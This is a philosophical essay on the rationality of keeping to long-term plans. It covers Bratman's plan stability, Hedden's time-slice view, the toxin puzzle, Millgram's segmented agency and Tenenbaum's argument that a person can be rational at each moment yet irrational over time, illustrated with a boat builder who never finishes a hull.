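Hadisi's theory divides the two men differently. The joiner may understand very well how his job fits into his life. He values his evenings with his children, and when overtime threatens them he rearranges his week. So he has a good deal of practical understanding, although he can't manage the building of a boat. The manager may have come to despise the yachts he builds and the people who buy them. If so, he launches them fully intentionally but not very autonomously. A person can therefore have practical understanding without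 the ability to manage a project, or the ability without the understanding, and the ability is closer to what the boat builder lacks.

Now suppose she takes a job in the yard, where the manager accepts no new drawings once work on a hull has begun. Within two years she has built a boat. The manager has only kept the design fixed while she worked. He hasn't taught her anything about boats, and he needn't have taught her anything about managing them either.

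But the manager, who plans, communicates and evaluates well at the yard, may have three unfinished hulls of his own at home. There he can change a design without having to face a client and a dozen annoyed joiners. If his ability to manage projects has not been enough to finish any of the hulls, a long project must require something more.

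## Plans as commitments, and whether a life must hang together

The yard manager could apply his rule against new drawings to the hulls at home. He would then have decided in advance how to treat every tempting design, and if he kept to that decision, he would probably finish a boat. Bratman thinks such commitments hold most long human projects together.

### How a plan works

People have imperfect information and limited time to think, so they can't decide afresh at every moment what to do. They also have to coordinate with one another. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argues that they therefore settle some practical questions in advance and fill in the details later.

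Suppose that in January the boat builder chooses a design and decides to plank the hull in May. Her plan is partial, since she hasn't decided where to buy her oak. But she can't make frames without oak, so she has to find a supplier before the spring. Her plan also narrows the options she needs to consider. If a neighbour offers her a month's paid work in May, she can turn it down because it clashes with the planking, without comparing it with everything else she might do that month. In May, she planks the hull without asking again whether to build this boat.

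A plan can be much smaller than this. In his review of Bratman's 2018 essays, *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram gives the example of Timna, who plans to study for the next couple of hours. Once she has decided, she can stop thinking about films, the gym and extra shifts at the restaurant where she used to work.

Plans are also useful when no option is better than the others. In one of Bratman's examples, a driver can take either of two freeways from Palo Alto to San Francisco, and her values don't settle which. She has to pick one and follow through. Some of the builder's designs may be just as evenly matched, in which case thinking more about their merits won't help her choose.

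Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, lists six roles that plans can play: laying out the steps of an action, closing deliberation, sparing the agent from deliberating again, guiding her when the time comes, keeping the action going, and helping her to resist temptation. He adds that these roles may be partly independent of one another. In the builder's case, her plans guide each day's work well but don't keep her going when an attractive drawing arrives.

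Ferrero also describes a computer architecture called IRMA, which uses Bratman's idea of an intention. Researchers can use it to compare artificial agents that revise their intentions in stubborn, opportunistic or capricious ways. Sergio Tenenbaum denies that agents need future-directed intentions, but most of the debate is about why people should keep to the ones they have.

### The norm the builder breaks

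Bratman holds that a planning agent is subject to norms of rationality, of which three matter most here:

- *Consistency.* She must be able to carry out all her intentions together, if her beliefs are true.
- *Means-end coherence.* If she intends an end, and believes that she can reach it only by settling on some means now, she must either intend the means or give up the end.
- *Stability.* Once she has settled on something, she should not drop it without a special reason.

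The first norm doesn't apply to desires. The builder can want to spend May in her shed and also want to spend it at sea, but she can't rationally intend to do both. Bratman meant his video-game player to show this difference. In the full example, the player knows that the two games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but aiming at both is still a sensible way to hit one. If aiming at a target meant intending to hit it, his intentions would be inconsistent, so Bratman concludes that he can try to hit each target without intending to hit it.

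On any given day, the builder satisfies the first two norms. She intends to finish only one hull, having given up on the others, and she takes the steps needed to finish it. The only norm she could be breaking is stability. But this norm allows people to change their minds for good reasons, and she had a reason each time, since the new design seemed better.

We can check how good this reason was by counting stages of work. Suppose she has completed four of the ten stages in her current design when she sees a drawing for a boat that needs only eight. Her current hull needs six more stages, so switching would delay the launch by two, and she should switch only if the new boat would be worth the extra work. If she switches because eight is fewer than ten, she is making a mistake, because she has left out the four stages she has already completed.

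If she does this sum correctly and still prefers the new boat, it is less clear that she breaks the norm. Plans nest, and she has kept her larger plan of building a boat while changing the smaller plan of how to build it. Bratman allows that when a person revises a lower-level plan after a sensible reassessment, perhaps because she has new information, keeping her higher-level plan normally supports the judgement that she is governing herself over time. The builder's first switch may well pass this test. Her switch to the third design is harder to call sensible, because by then she knew what had happened to the first two hulls.

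Ferrero's distinction between unified and merely continuous activity helps to describe what went wrong. People can make a heap of stones by adding one after another, with no idea of the whole, but they can't build a house that way. The builder has an idea of the whole hull whenever she works on one, so her work on each hull is unified. Over the two years, though, she responds to one drawing after another, much as someone adds stones to a heap.

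### Bratman's case for keeping to a plan

Bratman first defended stability by its results. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* emphasises that people often stick to a plan without considering whether to. Their habits determine when they reopen a question, and such habits can be better or worse. If the builder habitually ignored drawings after the fourth stage, she would sometimes miss a better boat, but she would finish one. Bratman's defence therefore has two levels. A habit is reasonable if it tends to serve the agent well, and her failure to reconsider on a particular day is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit.

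This defence works best if the question of switching never comes up. If the builder has already unrolled the new drawing and can see that switching would be better this time, it does not help to tell her that it is usually better not to look. J. J. C. Smart raised the same difficulty for utilitarians who think we should follow rules because doing so has good results. Someone who can see that breaking a rule would have better results this time, but still follows it, seems to be worshipping the rule. Bratman limits his two-level defence in order to avoid worshipping plans in this way.

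He later added a second defence, based on self-governance. A person governs herself only if there is an answer to where she stands on a practical question. If she intends to sell her boat in June and also to sail it all summer, there is no such answer. Governing herself over time also requires her actions at different times to connect with one another. Bratman compares this to acting with other people. She fits her earlier and later plans together much as the members of a string quartet fit their plans together. If she has a reason to govern herself, she has a reason to follow the norms in each particular case, not just to have good habits.

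Bratman calls the resulting view a modest plan conservatism. It matters most when a person's reasons don't settle what to do. In Sartre's example, a young man must stay with his mother or join the Free French, and he can't weigh one claim against the other. Sartre thought that past resolutions have no power over us, so the young man would be free to reverse his choice every morning. Bratman disagrees, because he thinks that once the young man has chosen, he has some reason to stay with his choice, even though the other option was no worse.

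This is close to the builder's situation if her designs are good in different ways, one faster and another drier in rough weather. She knows which one she started without being able to say which is best.

### Whether a decision can create a reason

Suppose I decide, for no good reason, to cover my dinghy in gold leaf. If my decision gives me a reason to buy gold leaf, I seem to have created a reason out of nothing. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps. The problem is more serious if the plan is wicked, because deciding to poison a neighbour doesn't give a man a reason to buy poison.

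Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny conclude that the norms are a myth. In their view, reasons come from what is valuable, not from what a person has decided. If gilding the dinghy isn't worthwhile, deciding to do it gives me no reason to buy gold leaf. Kolodny suspects that anyone who cares about coherence for its own sake just cares about "psychic tidiness".

In *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance*, Bratman replies that people normally do have a reason to follow the norms, namely their reason to govern themselves. I had that reason before I thought of gilding anything, so my deciding to gild something didn't create it. It also only favours making my ends and means fit together, which I can do just as well by giving up the gilding. And if the poisoner has a reason of this kind, it is trivial compared with his reasons not to kill anyone.

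Kieran Setiya uses intentions that a person can't change to object to the claim that we have a reason to be coherent. If I can't give up my intention to gild the dinghy, I can be coherent only by buying gold leaf, so my reason to be coherent seems to become a reason to buy it. One answer is that someone stuck with such an intention isn't governing himself in that matter, and merely taking the means won't change that. This seems right, but it works only if our reason to be coherent comes from a reason to govern ourselves.

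Millgram doubts that self-governance can provide this justification. If the argument is that we want to govern ourselves and can do so only by planning, it assumes that people should take the means to their ends, which is what Raz and Kolodny deny. It is also unclear how much people want to govern themselves. They read romances about being swept away by passion, have children who make planning difficult, and use their phones to rearrange lunch at the last minute. Another difficulty is that a battalion commander who carries out someone else's orders has to fit means to ends as carefully as anyone. If he doesn't, he seems to fail in the same way as a person who runs her own life and doesn't fit means to ends.

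Millgram suggests that Bratman should treat coherence as a precondition of having a standpoint rather than as a means to something people want. Unless my ends and means fit together, there may be no fact about what I have decided for anyone to assess. This argument supports consistency and means-end coherence better than it supports stability, because the builder has a clear standpoint on any given day even though it differs from the one she had the previous spring.

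### Whether only the present matters

Brian Hedden would say that her standpoint last spring has no direct bearing on what is rational for her today. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* distinguishes *synchronic* requirements, which concern how things should be at one time, from *diachronic* requirements, which concern how they should be across time. Hedden's time-slice view is that all fundamental requirements of rationality are synchronic.

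The view rests on the plausible thought that what is rational for me now depends on what is in my mind now. Suppose the builder bangs her head, forgets that she chose a design, and chooses a different one the next morning. We wouldn't call her irrational, although she has departed from a plan without a special reason. Her earlier choice seems to matter only if she remembers it or still cares about it, and then her present attitudes already take account of it.

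Long projects look like a problem for Hedden. A review of his *Reasons Without Persons* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* observes that someone who wants to finish a bachelor's degree seems to need some unity over time. Hedden can reply that a student has a reason to go to class each day because she wants the degree that day and believes that going will help. As long as she keeps wanting it, she can graduate without obeying any diachronic norm.

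Partial plans are harder for him to explain. Suppose the student decides in September to write a thesis and still has no topic in March. She didn't have to choose one on any particular day in between, yet something has gone wrong. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one diachronic norm, which is to fill in the details of such plans. It also considers whether synchronic norms could replace this one. One might require her, for example, to choose a topic as soon as she believes she can't put it off any longer. But if she keeps believing she can put it off, that norm never applies.

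Hedden can criticise the boat builder too, if he can find a fault in her at some moment. When she starts her third hull, she remembers abandoning the first two, so she has evidence that she will abandon this one. If she confidently expects to finish it, her belief doesn't fit her evidence. But if she doesn't expect to finish it and just prefers the new design, he can't fault her. Anyone who still finds her irrational has to explain how an old intention can have authority over her.

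In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, Hinchman (2017) points out that an intention makes it rational to follow through later, even if the agent would abandon it on reconsidering. The difficulty is that surely the person who acts should decide what is rational for her then. Hinchman answers that when someone forms an intention, she expects her later self to be carried along by a story in which she is taking part. Ferrero has suggested elsewhere that people delegate decisions to their past selves, whom they trust to have decided as they would have. Millgram objects that a person who needs a reason to listen to her past self is already thinking of herself as a committee of momentary people. Drawing on Thomas Nagel, he thinks that someone whose life really extends through time acts on her earlier decisions without needing such a reason.

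This describes people who keep to their plans, but does less to show that they should. Hedden could accept that most of us stick to our decisions and still deny that abandoning them would be irrational.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle that shows how little a plan can sometimes bind the person who makes it. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you meet the condition, you will have the money by morning, and you needn't drink the toxin to keep it.

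By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You will therefore have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. You know this tonight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Resolving very firmly to do it won't solve the problem unless the resolution would still give you a reason to drink tomorrow.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes describe two views that Bratman wants to avoid. Both accept that you can rationally intend to do something only if you can expect it to be rational when the time comes. On the first, called *sophistication*, what is rational at any time depends on how you rank your options then. Tomorrow you will rank not drinking first, so you can't rationally intend to drink. That seems correct. But suppose the builder knows in January that in May she will briefly prefer some new design. On this view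 she can't rationally intend to finish her present hull, even if in the autumn she will regret abandoning it.

On the second view, *strong resolution*, your ranking when you made the plan takes precedence. The builder can then resolve in January to ignore the drawings she sees in May. But if tonight you rank drinking the toxin as part of the best plan, you should drink it tomorrow, when you have nothing to gain. MIT OpenCourseWare compares such a person to a machine locked into its plan.

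In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman proposes a *no-regret condition*, which treats the two cases differently. It asks you to look ahead to the end of the plan:

1. If you stick with the plan, will you then be glad that you did?
2. If you don't stick with it, will you then regret that you didn't?

If the answer to both questions is yes, it can be rational to keep to the plan despite your current preference. The builder would be glad of a finished boat in the autumn and would regret a fourth abandoned hull, so she should ignore the drawing. But drinking the toxin would put you in pain tomorrow evening for nothing, and you wouldn't regret leaving it undrunk, because drinking it couldn't have affected the money.

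The condition gives plausible answers in these cases, but it depends on how people will feel later. If the builder finishes her first hull and spends every trip in it wishing she had built the second, she can answer no to the first question, and the condition doesn't support sticking with the plan. It also assumes that her feelings at the end should count for more than her feelings now. According to *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman, 2017), Bratman first justified the condition by our practical need for stable intentions, and later by a broader account of which attitudes have the authority to speak for an agent. A time-slicer will ask why an attitude the builder doesn't have yet should have any such authority.

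### Segmented lives

Bratman's broader account relies partly on *policies*, which are plans that cover a kind of case rather than a single occasion. Some policies concern what to treat as a reason. For example, a recruitment committee may resolve to give an applicant's field heavy weight and to ignore rank, and an individual can adopt similar policies for her own decisions. On the reconstruction of Bratman's view in *Segmented Agency* (Millgram 2013), lasting policies of this kind give a person's life a continuous structure and make her the same agent over the years, so she governs herself when she acts on them.

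Millgram thinks the last step needs an argument. A book's cover holds it together, but what is printed on the cover may not be what the book says. But his main objection is that no single thing holds a human life together. Other species adapt to their surroundings over many generations, but a person can adapt by learning a new way of life, and can do so several times. She may be a philosopher for some years, then a party journalist, and then a media consultant. Each occupation has its own vocabulary, standards and ideas about what counts as a good reason. Millgram calls human beings "serial hyperspecializers".

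Plans work well within an occupation because its circumstances are fairly stable, but they may be useless when circumstances change beyond recognition. Millgram imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s whose policies are to take the advice of his old doctoral supervisor, to ignore wild rumours when making important choices, and to keep politics out of his career. He loses his post and has to wear a star. He hears rumours about what is happening to people who have been "resettled", but his supervisor tells him not to take it so seriously.

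If the professor keeps to his policies, he will stay in Germany and probably be murdered. He ought to drop them all and leave, and in doing so he would be thinking for himself more clearly than at any other point in his life. But the decision to leave wouldn't follow from any of his policies, so Bratman's account doesn't explain how it could be fully his own.

An obvious reply is that he needs a better policy, such as one for emergencies. Millgram answers that every situation may have a suitable policy without any one policy suiting them all. The prisoner with two levers had the same problem. A policy meant to cover everything would also have to cover situations nobody had thought about, and adopting one would be foolish.

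Millgram therefore distinguishes *segmented* agents from *fragmented* ones. Little holds a fragmented agent's conduct together, so she decides one thing and does another, or pursues projects that defeat each other. A segmented agent organises her conduct with plans and policies for years at a time, but no plan or policy connects one of these periods with the next. Millgram thinks segmentation is often better than unity, since someone who changes her way of life may do well to discard her old goals and standards and even forget much of what she knew. Unity looks compulsory because philosophers have usually contrasted it with fragmentation instead.

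He suggests that boredom and frustration help people recognise when to move on. A philosopher may leave the profession for reasons he would have dismissed while in it. He may still be responding sensibly to his situation, even if he cannot say why he is leaving and feels that it has just happened to him. This conflicts with Anscombe's picture, in which an agent can say what she is doing and why.

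None of this excuses the builder. Her standards and occupation stayed the same for two years, and Millgram says segments rarely last less than several years, so her unstable planning falls within one segment, where he agrees that plans are useful. But if she abandons each hull because building has begun to bore her, her boredom may be a good reason to give up building boats, and starting another hull would then be the wrong response.

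### The politician who changes his goals

People can also make large changes without leaving their occupation. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, describes agency as a matter of staying on track. If I kick a ball towards my car, a gust of wind can blow it off course, but if I walk there, I lean into the wind and go round any children in the way, so I normally reach it. People also have to be able to resist reasons for doing something else. A friend of Millgram's has decided to keep some time free of work, but there are convincing reasons for doing everything on her endless list of tasks now.

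Keeping a long-term commitment doesn't always require a fixed goal. Millgram's example is a politician committed to serving his constituents and his party. Circumstances keep changing, so he stays in politics by regularly changing his goals, and even his principles. If he had clung to his original goals, he would soon have been unable to serve anyone.

Someone may object that the politician has had one goal all along, to serve his constituents. Millgram replies that a goal is something one can finish, and there is no point at which the politician has completely served them. The politician also keeps revising his idea of what serving them involves, as a good teacher keeps revising her idea of what she is trying to do. Ferrero mentions similar activities, which Talbot Brewer calls "dialectical". For example, friends may keep rethinking the nature of their friendship for as long as it lasts.

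The builder resembles the politician in that she keeps changing her designs but remains committed to having a boat. But a boat can be finished, and she starts over with every new hull. The politician's changes also help him cope with pressures that would otherwise end his career, whereas nothing was stopping the builder from finishing her first hull. A novelist falls between the two. She may have to change her idea of the book to write a good one, but if she changes it every month she will never finish.

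Millgram concludes that what keeps people on track depends on their surroundings. Following Candace Vogler, he holds that planning suits people who have savings and live among others who keep to their plans. Someone so poor that a small bill upsets her arrangements can't rely on it, and neither can someone living in a failed state. Other ways of running one's life fail in other circumstances. A courtier who wants only to rise among the nobility has nothing left to aim for after a revolution abolishes it, and a person who does more of whatever feels good may become an addict. The builder has money, timber and a quiet shed, so her conditions are close to ideal for planning.

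### How much has to fit together

Bratman calls *Segmented Agency* a deep challenge to his account of self-governance. But a defender of planning can point out that the norms require much less than a unified life. Consistency and means-end coherence concern what a person intends at one time. Stability allows her to abandon a plan for a good reason, which can be a better occupation. If the builder gives up boats after ten years to become a teacher, she needn't have broken any of the norms.

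The professor's case is also less one-sided than it looks. He wanted to live, and to protect the people close to him, long before he adopted any policy about rumours. We can therefore describe him as giving up some narrow policies for something he had cared about all along. Even a very abrupt change of life is also rarely free of plans for long. Once the professor decides to leave, he has to start planning again immediately, because he needs papers, money and a train, in the right order.

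This reply is weaker when people change what they care about most. Millgram mentions communists who outlived the relevance of communism. A man who gives up the ideal he organised his life around may have no deeper policy that explains why he should, and he may even have been wrong about what would count as a good reason to change his mind. Bratman can say that he offers one model of self-governance and has never claimed it is the only one. Millgram accepts this but thinks it leaves us with at most half a theory of agency.

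Some philosophers demand more unity than Bratman does. According to Christine Korsgaard, an action is fully someone's own only if it comes from the person as a whole, as a law comes from a state with a constitution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* points out that states don't have to control everything that happens within them. They may direct most production during a war, but in peacetime they usually leave it to competing firms. Likewise, a person may need to act as a unified whole only in some circumstances.

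The positions therefore differ more about whole lives than about ordinary projects. Hedden requires only that a person's attitudes fit together at each moment, and any further unity depends on how they happen to develop. Bratman adds a presumption in favour of what she has already decided, which good reasons can outweigh. He also thinks that governing herself over time requires further connections between her plans. Millgram wants about as much coherence as Bratman does within a segment of a life. Between segments, he requires only that the same person lives through both and that she manages the change intelligently.

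Bratman and Millgram can therefore agree that the builder should have finished a hull, if she really wanted a boat. They have more trouble saying when she should have refused a new drawing. The first and second switches may each have been sensible on their own. If she presumes in favour of her current plan, she needs a better reason to switch than she otherwise would, but each new drawing could be good enough to meet that standard.

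## Rational at each moment and irrational over the whole

The boat builder may therefore have gone wrong even though no single switch was the mistake. Sergio Tenenbaum thinks long projects often fail this way. In *Rational Powers in Action* (2020), he argues that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment during it.

### Starting from what people are doing

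Decision theorists begin with a person's preferences at a moment. On the standard theory, she should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, begins with actions that are already under way. For example, if I am making a cake, I make the batter as part of that longer action and for its sake. Making the batter also takes time.

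He calls this the extended theory of rationality. Its main principle is that someone pursuing an end takes means that are together sufficient for it. He derives a second principle from this, that she gives up at least one of her ends if she realises she can't reach them all. The theory places no limits on what the ends may be. Putting up a monument to the philosopher Jakob Fries in one's back garden may be a stupid end, but a person can still pursue it coherently and efficiently.

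Tenenbaum describes daydreaming on the subway until he reached his stop. At any point he could have marked a student's paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. If rationality meant always choosing the best option, he would have repeatedly failed to be rational. Decision theorists can excuse him because nobody has time to compare every seat, but he thinks he needs no excuse, since he was travelling to work and got there.

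Most ends leave a good deal open. Haase (2023), in *Tenenbaum on instrumental reason and the end of procrastination*, lists several ways they can do so. The content of an end may be vague. For example, nobody can say exactly how long a novel has to be. The agent's first idea of the end may not exclude things she would reject, so a novelist may discover only from a draft that she doesn't want to write a comic novel. The agent may also not have decided how good the result has to be.

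Tenenbaum calls extended actions with gaps in them *gappy*. While baking a cake, I turn on the oven, check on the cat, whip the eggs, listen to the radio and measure the flour. My end limits what I may do even in the gaps, when I am busy with the cat or the radio. If you ring then to ask for help moving house, I have to say I can't come because I'm baking.

### The cake and the radio

For the same reason, I can't listen to the radio for too long. Tenenbaum's argument about how long is too long has the following steps:

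1. My end is an acceptable cake, and I haven't fixed exactly how good it must be or when it must be ready.
2. So there is no exact moment at which listening for one more millisecond takes me from having enough time for an acceptable cake to not having enough.
3. At each moment, I would rather listen for another millisecond than go back to baking.
4. So at each moment it is rational to go on listening, since I prefer to and it makes no difference to the cake.
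5. If I go on listening at every moment, the whipped eggs turn to mush and I never bake the cake, although I was pursuing that end.
6. Someone who pursues an end and knowingly fails to take sufficient means to it is irrational.

I was therefore rational at each moment but irrational over the afternoon. A baker who turned off the radio in good time was also rational at each moment, but she was rational over the whole afternoon too. Tenenbaum concludes that an agent's rationality through an interval does not *supervene* on her rationality at each moment in it, meaning that the first can differ even when the second does not. He calls this the *nonsupervenience thesis*.

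Someone might object to the fifth step that I must have given up on the cake at some point, in which case I merely changed my mind. Tenenbaum answers that some of what people do makes sense only as a means to the end they are failing to reach. Haase suggests that a failing author might have other ends, such as enjoying the process of writing. Tenenbaum (2023), in *Rational Powers in Interaction*, replies that this is much less plausible for someone who keeps typing bits of a grant proposal and never completes it.

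If reason required me at every moment to do what I most preferred then, I could never bake a cake with the radio on. Tenenbaum therefore holds that I have permission to act against my preference for the sake of the cake, and that I must use this permission often enough. But I am never required to use it at a particular moment, because my end has no deadline that exact. He thus rejects the time-slice view without relying on Bratman's norm of stability, since I am bound by the baking I am engaged in, not by an earlier decision to bake.

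### Sixty days for a novel

Putting numbers into a similar case shows how much depends on the second step. A novelist has 100 free days. On any given day she would rather take the day off than write, but she would rather have written her novel than have taken all 100 days off.

Suppose the novel needs exactly 60 days of writing and she has 100 days, so she can take 40 off. Her 41st day off leaves her at most 59 days to write. If she knows how long the novel takes, she knowingly makes finishing it impossible that day. So if she fails by taking too many days off, she always makes a definite mistake on a particular day, whether in the sixth week or near the end.

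Now suppose the novel needs "about 60" days. Seventy would clearly be enough and 50 clearly too few, but in between it is unclear whether the novel would be acceptable.

| Days off so far | Writing days still possible | If she needs exactly 60 | If she needs about 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | Enough | Clearly enough |
| 40 | 60 | Just enough | Unclear |
| 41 | 59 | Too few | Unclear |
| 50 | 50 | Too few | Clearly too few |

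Somewhere between her 30th and 50th days off, she loses her chance to write an acceptable novel, but we can't point to a day when this happens. One more day of writing never seems to turn an unacceptable novel into an acceptable one. So the second step of the argument is false if she needs exactly 60 days and plausible if she needs about 60.

This is the reasoning of the ancient sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap. It can't be right at every step, since it would imply that 100 days off leave enough time for a novel. Some philosophers conclude that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, there is an exact number behind "about 60", and one particular day off left the novelist too little time to finish. Tenenbaum allows for this possibility. If there is a last moment for going back to the cake, he says,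 he can't know when it is, and a principle meant to guide people can't require them to stop at a moment they can't identify.

But people can guard against a limit even if they don't know where it is. Suppose the novel is equally likely to need any whole number of writing days from 51 to 70. The novelist's 31st day off then lowers her chance of finishing from 100 per cent to 95, and each further day off, up to the 50th, lowers it by another five percentage points. Suppose also that she values all her days off equally and would rather write for 70 days and finish than take all 100 off. The novel is then worth more to her than 70 days off, so a 5 per cent chance of it is worth more than three and a half days off. A decision theorist can therefore say that her 31st day off is a mistake, and that she could have known this at the time.

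Tenenbaum would not grant everything this calculation assumes. If it is indeterminate how much writing is enough, the novelist has no exact threshold to be uncertain about. Tenenbaum also doubts that people's ends determine such exact values. He asks whether someone is better off reading 3,182 novels and barely doing his job, or reading 3,181 and working slightly more, a question few people could answer. But the novelist doesn't need exact values to see that her days of writing must together account for the difference between a novel and no novel, which suggests that at least some of them matter more than a day off. To resist this, Tenenbaum has to deny that the values add up in this way, in addition to relying on vagueness.

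He claims that vagueness isn't essential. According to a note to Tenenbaum, in *Rational Powers in Action III*, repeated gambles can produce a very similar structure. Suppose a builder can spend each evening either hauling her finished dinghy up the beach or seeing friends. If she leaves it by the water, there is a 2 per cent chance that a storm will wreck it that night. She may think one evening with her friends is worth that risk. But after 100 of these evenings the dinghy has only about a 13 per cent chance of having survived (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and she may not think 100 evenings are worth the combined risk. The example involves no vagueness, and the risk is the same every evening.

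A decision theorist will reply that if an evening is worth more to her than 2 per cent of the dinghy, then 100 equally good evenings are worth more than two dinghies, and she has nothing to regret. On this view, if she does regret them, the first evening was already a bad choice. Repeated gambles therefore support Tenenbaum only if it can be rational to accept each gamble and reject the whole series, which decision theorists deny.

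### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum's main case against decision theory is Warren Quinn's puzzle of the *self-torturer*. A scientist fits a woman with a device that gives her electric shocks. It has many settings, each so slightly stronger than the one before that she can barely tell them apart. In Tenenbaum's version, she receives $100,000 each time she moves up a setting, and she can never move back down. At every setting, another $100,000 seems worth a difference she can hardly feel. But after 1,000 steps, say, she has $100 million and is in agony, and she would gladly return all the money to be rid of the device.

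Her preferences are circular, because she prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers the first to the last. Whichever setting she stops at, she prefers another, so she has no best setting to choose. Tenenbaum concludes that she should *satisfice*, or settle for a setting that is good enough. He thinks that even an ideally rational person would have to do this, whereas people usually defend satisficing as a concession to our limited time and intelligence.

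Decision theorists must say there is a last setting at which she may stop, and that going further would be a mistake. Tenenbaum objects that this conflicts with a constraint he calls *nonsegmentation*, which is that taking the money at any single step would be rational if one faced that step on its own.

Suppose the last permissible setting is 25. Another woman has a bad back that already hurts as much as setting 25. Researchers offer her $100,000 to test a cosmetic product that will make her pain as bad as setting 26. She won't feel the difference, and the money would pay for a new kitchen she has been looking forward to. It seems absurd to call her irrational if she accepts. But if she is as rich as the self-torturer and has the same preferences, a decision theorist must give the same verdict on both.

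Tenenbaum can treat the self-torturer and the woman with the bad back differently. The self-torturer's end of living without much pain is at stake in the whole series of choices, so she has permission to turn down money for its sake. The other woman faces only one choice, which doesn't endanger that end.

A decision theorist might say that nobody can know which setting is the last permissible one. That explains why 25 seems arbitrary, but accepting a one-off offer at the last permissible setting would still be a mistake, though an excusable one. It may be better to accept this conclusion. The self-torturer would give back more than $100 million to undo 1,000 steps, so if the harms of the steps add up, at least one step must do her more harm than its $100,000 payment does her good. The woman with the bad back may be facing such a step. We then have to believe that an imperceptible change in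 her pain is worse for her than going without the kitchen. Tenenbaum finds this very implausible, but the alternative is to deny that the harm of the whole series consists of the harms of its steps.

A different reply is that the self-torturer should resolve in advance to stop at 25 and then do so. But when she gets there, she will prefer 26, and a plan to stop at 26 would have been just as good. Bratman answers that if she abandons her plan at 25, she may reasonably expect to slide all the way to 1,000 (reported in Mayr 2023, *The action-guidingness of rational principles and the problem of our own imperfections*). Tenenbaum asks why she should expect this, since she might take one more step and then stop.

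Mayr thinks that a serious risk of sliding is reason enough to stop, given how terrible the pain would be. If she can rely on herself to stop in time, he adds, she never needed the plan. This is a good defence of planning for people who don't entirely trust themselves, but it doesn't show that a person with perfect self-control would be irrational to take one more step.

### Practical judgement and intermediate policies

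An ideally rational novelist would write on enough days without needing a rule about days off. Tenenbaum calls this ability *practical judgment* and describes it as a virtue, roughly the capacity to pursue an indeterminate end over a long time when the end doesn't determine which steps to take or when to take them. He doesn't think a further principle could replace it, because any principle that picked out particular days would be stricter than her end requires.

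Most people have too little of this virtue to rely on it alone, so they adopt what he calls *intermediate policies*, such as writing 2,000 words a week or 300 words a day. The two policies produce nearly the same total (300 words a day is 2,100 a week), but the weekly one lets a writer take Wednesday off and catch up on Saturday. A stricter policy makes it easier to notice falling behind, but harder to fit in anything else. Someone who can't enjoy a beautiful day in March because her schedule doesn't allow for it has the vice of inflexibility, though procrastination is more common.

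Suppose the novelist decides to write on at least six days in every ten. Her fifth day off within any ten breaks the policy, and she can know this on the day. The policy gives her an exact limit, which the novel does not. If she keeps to it, she will have written on at least 60 days by the end. But she also knows that breaking the policy once may do the novel no harm, so she still needs some reason to respect the limit when she reaches it.

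The same problem can also arise on a smaller scale within a policy. Tenenbaum's example is a rule of working on a book from nine until seven with a couple of breaks. The rule doesn't fix exactly when a break has to end, so he can roughly follow it and still waste the day. Making the rule stricter wouldn't necessarily help.

For the purposes of his theory, Tenenbaum treats policies as long gappy actions, but Haase doubts that they all fit this description. Someone can maintain a policy of breaking up fights when nobody around her is fighting. If the policy were a longer action that she had to keep going by breaking up fights, she might have to look for one during a long peace. Such a policy is more like a standing way of behaving. A policy of writing 2,000 words a week is closer to what Tenenbaum has in mind, because a writer who never writes isn't following it.

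### Whether some moments are irrational after all

In 2023 the journal *Philosophical Inquiries* published a symposium on Tenenbaum's book. Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, agrees with much of the book but doubts that people can fail in this way without being irrational at any moment. Andreou distinguishes what a person completes in a moment from what they are doing at that moment, which they may never complete. For example, someone browsing the web with a document called "book" open may at that moment be frittering away her life. Reading one web page isn't irrational, but frittering away her life may be, if it is incompatible with her end. She would then be irrational at that moment because of the longer action she is engaged in.

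Tenenbaum replies that frittering away one's life is more like killing than like crossing a street, since nobody is killing a person who doesn't die, except metaphorically. Similarly, someone who pulls herself together next year was not frittering away her life this year. He adds that he could retreat to a weaker claim that Andreou accepts, that an agent's rationality at each moment doesn't determine her rationality over a period. He would then not have to insist that she may be rational at every moment but irrational over the whole.

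Ordinary speech doesn't clearly support his reply. "I was frittering away my life until the accident" and "The infection was killing him until the antibiotics worked" both sound natural. Andreou still has to explain what makes it true now that someone is frittering away her life, and she appeals to the person's dispositions. By her third hull, the boat builder is evidently disposed to abandon designs, so on an ordinary working day it may already be true that she is filling a shed with unfinished hulls. This would have been much less clear in her first month. Andreou's proposal therefore lets us criticise the builder before she has finally failed, though it doesn't identify the first bad switch.

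### How good an acceptable result must be

Andreou also thinks that "good enough" is too low a standard. Suppose the self-torturer would find it satisfactory to stop at setting 0 but great to stop at 20. It would be odd for her to settle for 0. Andreou proposes that when there is no best option, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the highest category available. If some settings are great, the self-torturer must stop at a great one. If every setting is bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable.

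Tenenbaum agrees that people sort things into such categories when they have a single end in view. For example, he calls a meal at Geranium in Copenhagen superb, at least by reputation, and one at his local taqueria pretty good. He is less sure that similar categories exist for combinations of money and pain, because he doesn't see what they would be based on. They might depend on how strongly a person desires each thing, but he denies that the strength of a desire affects instrumental rationality. He suspects that his view and Andreou's may differ in little more than notation.

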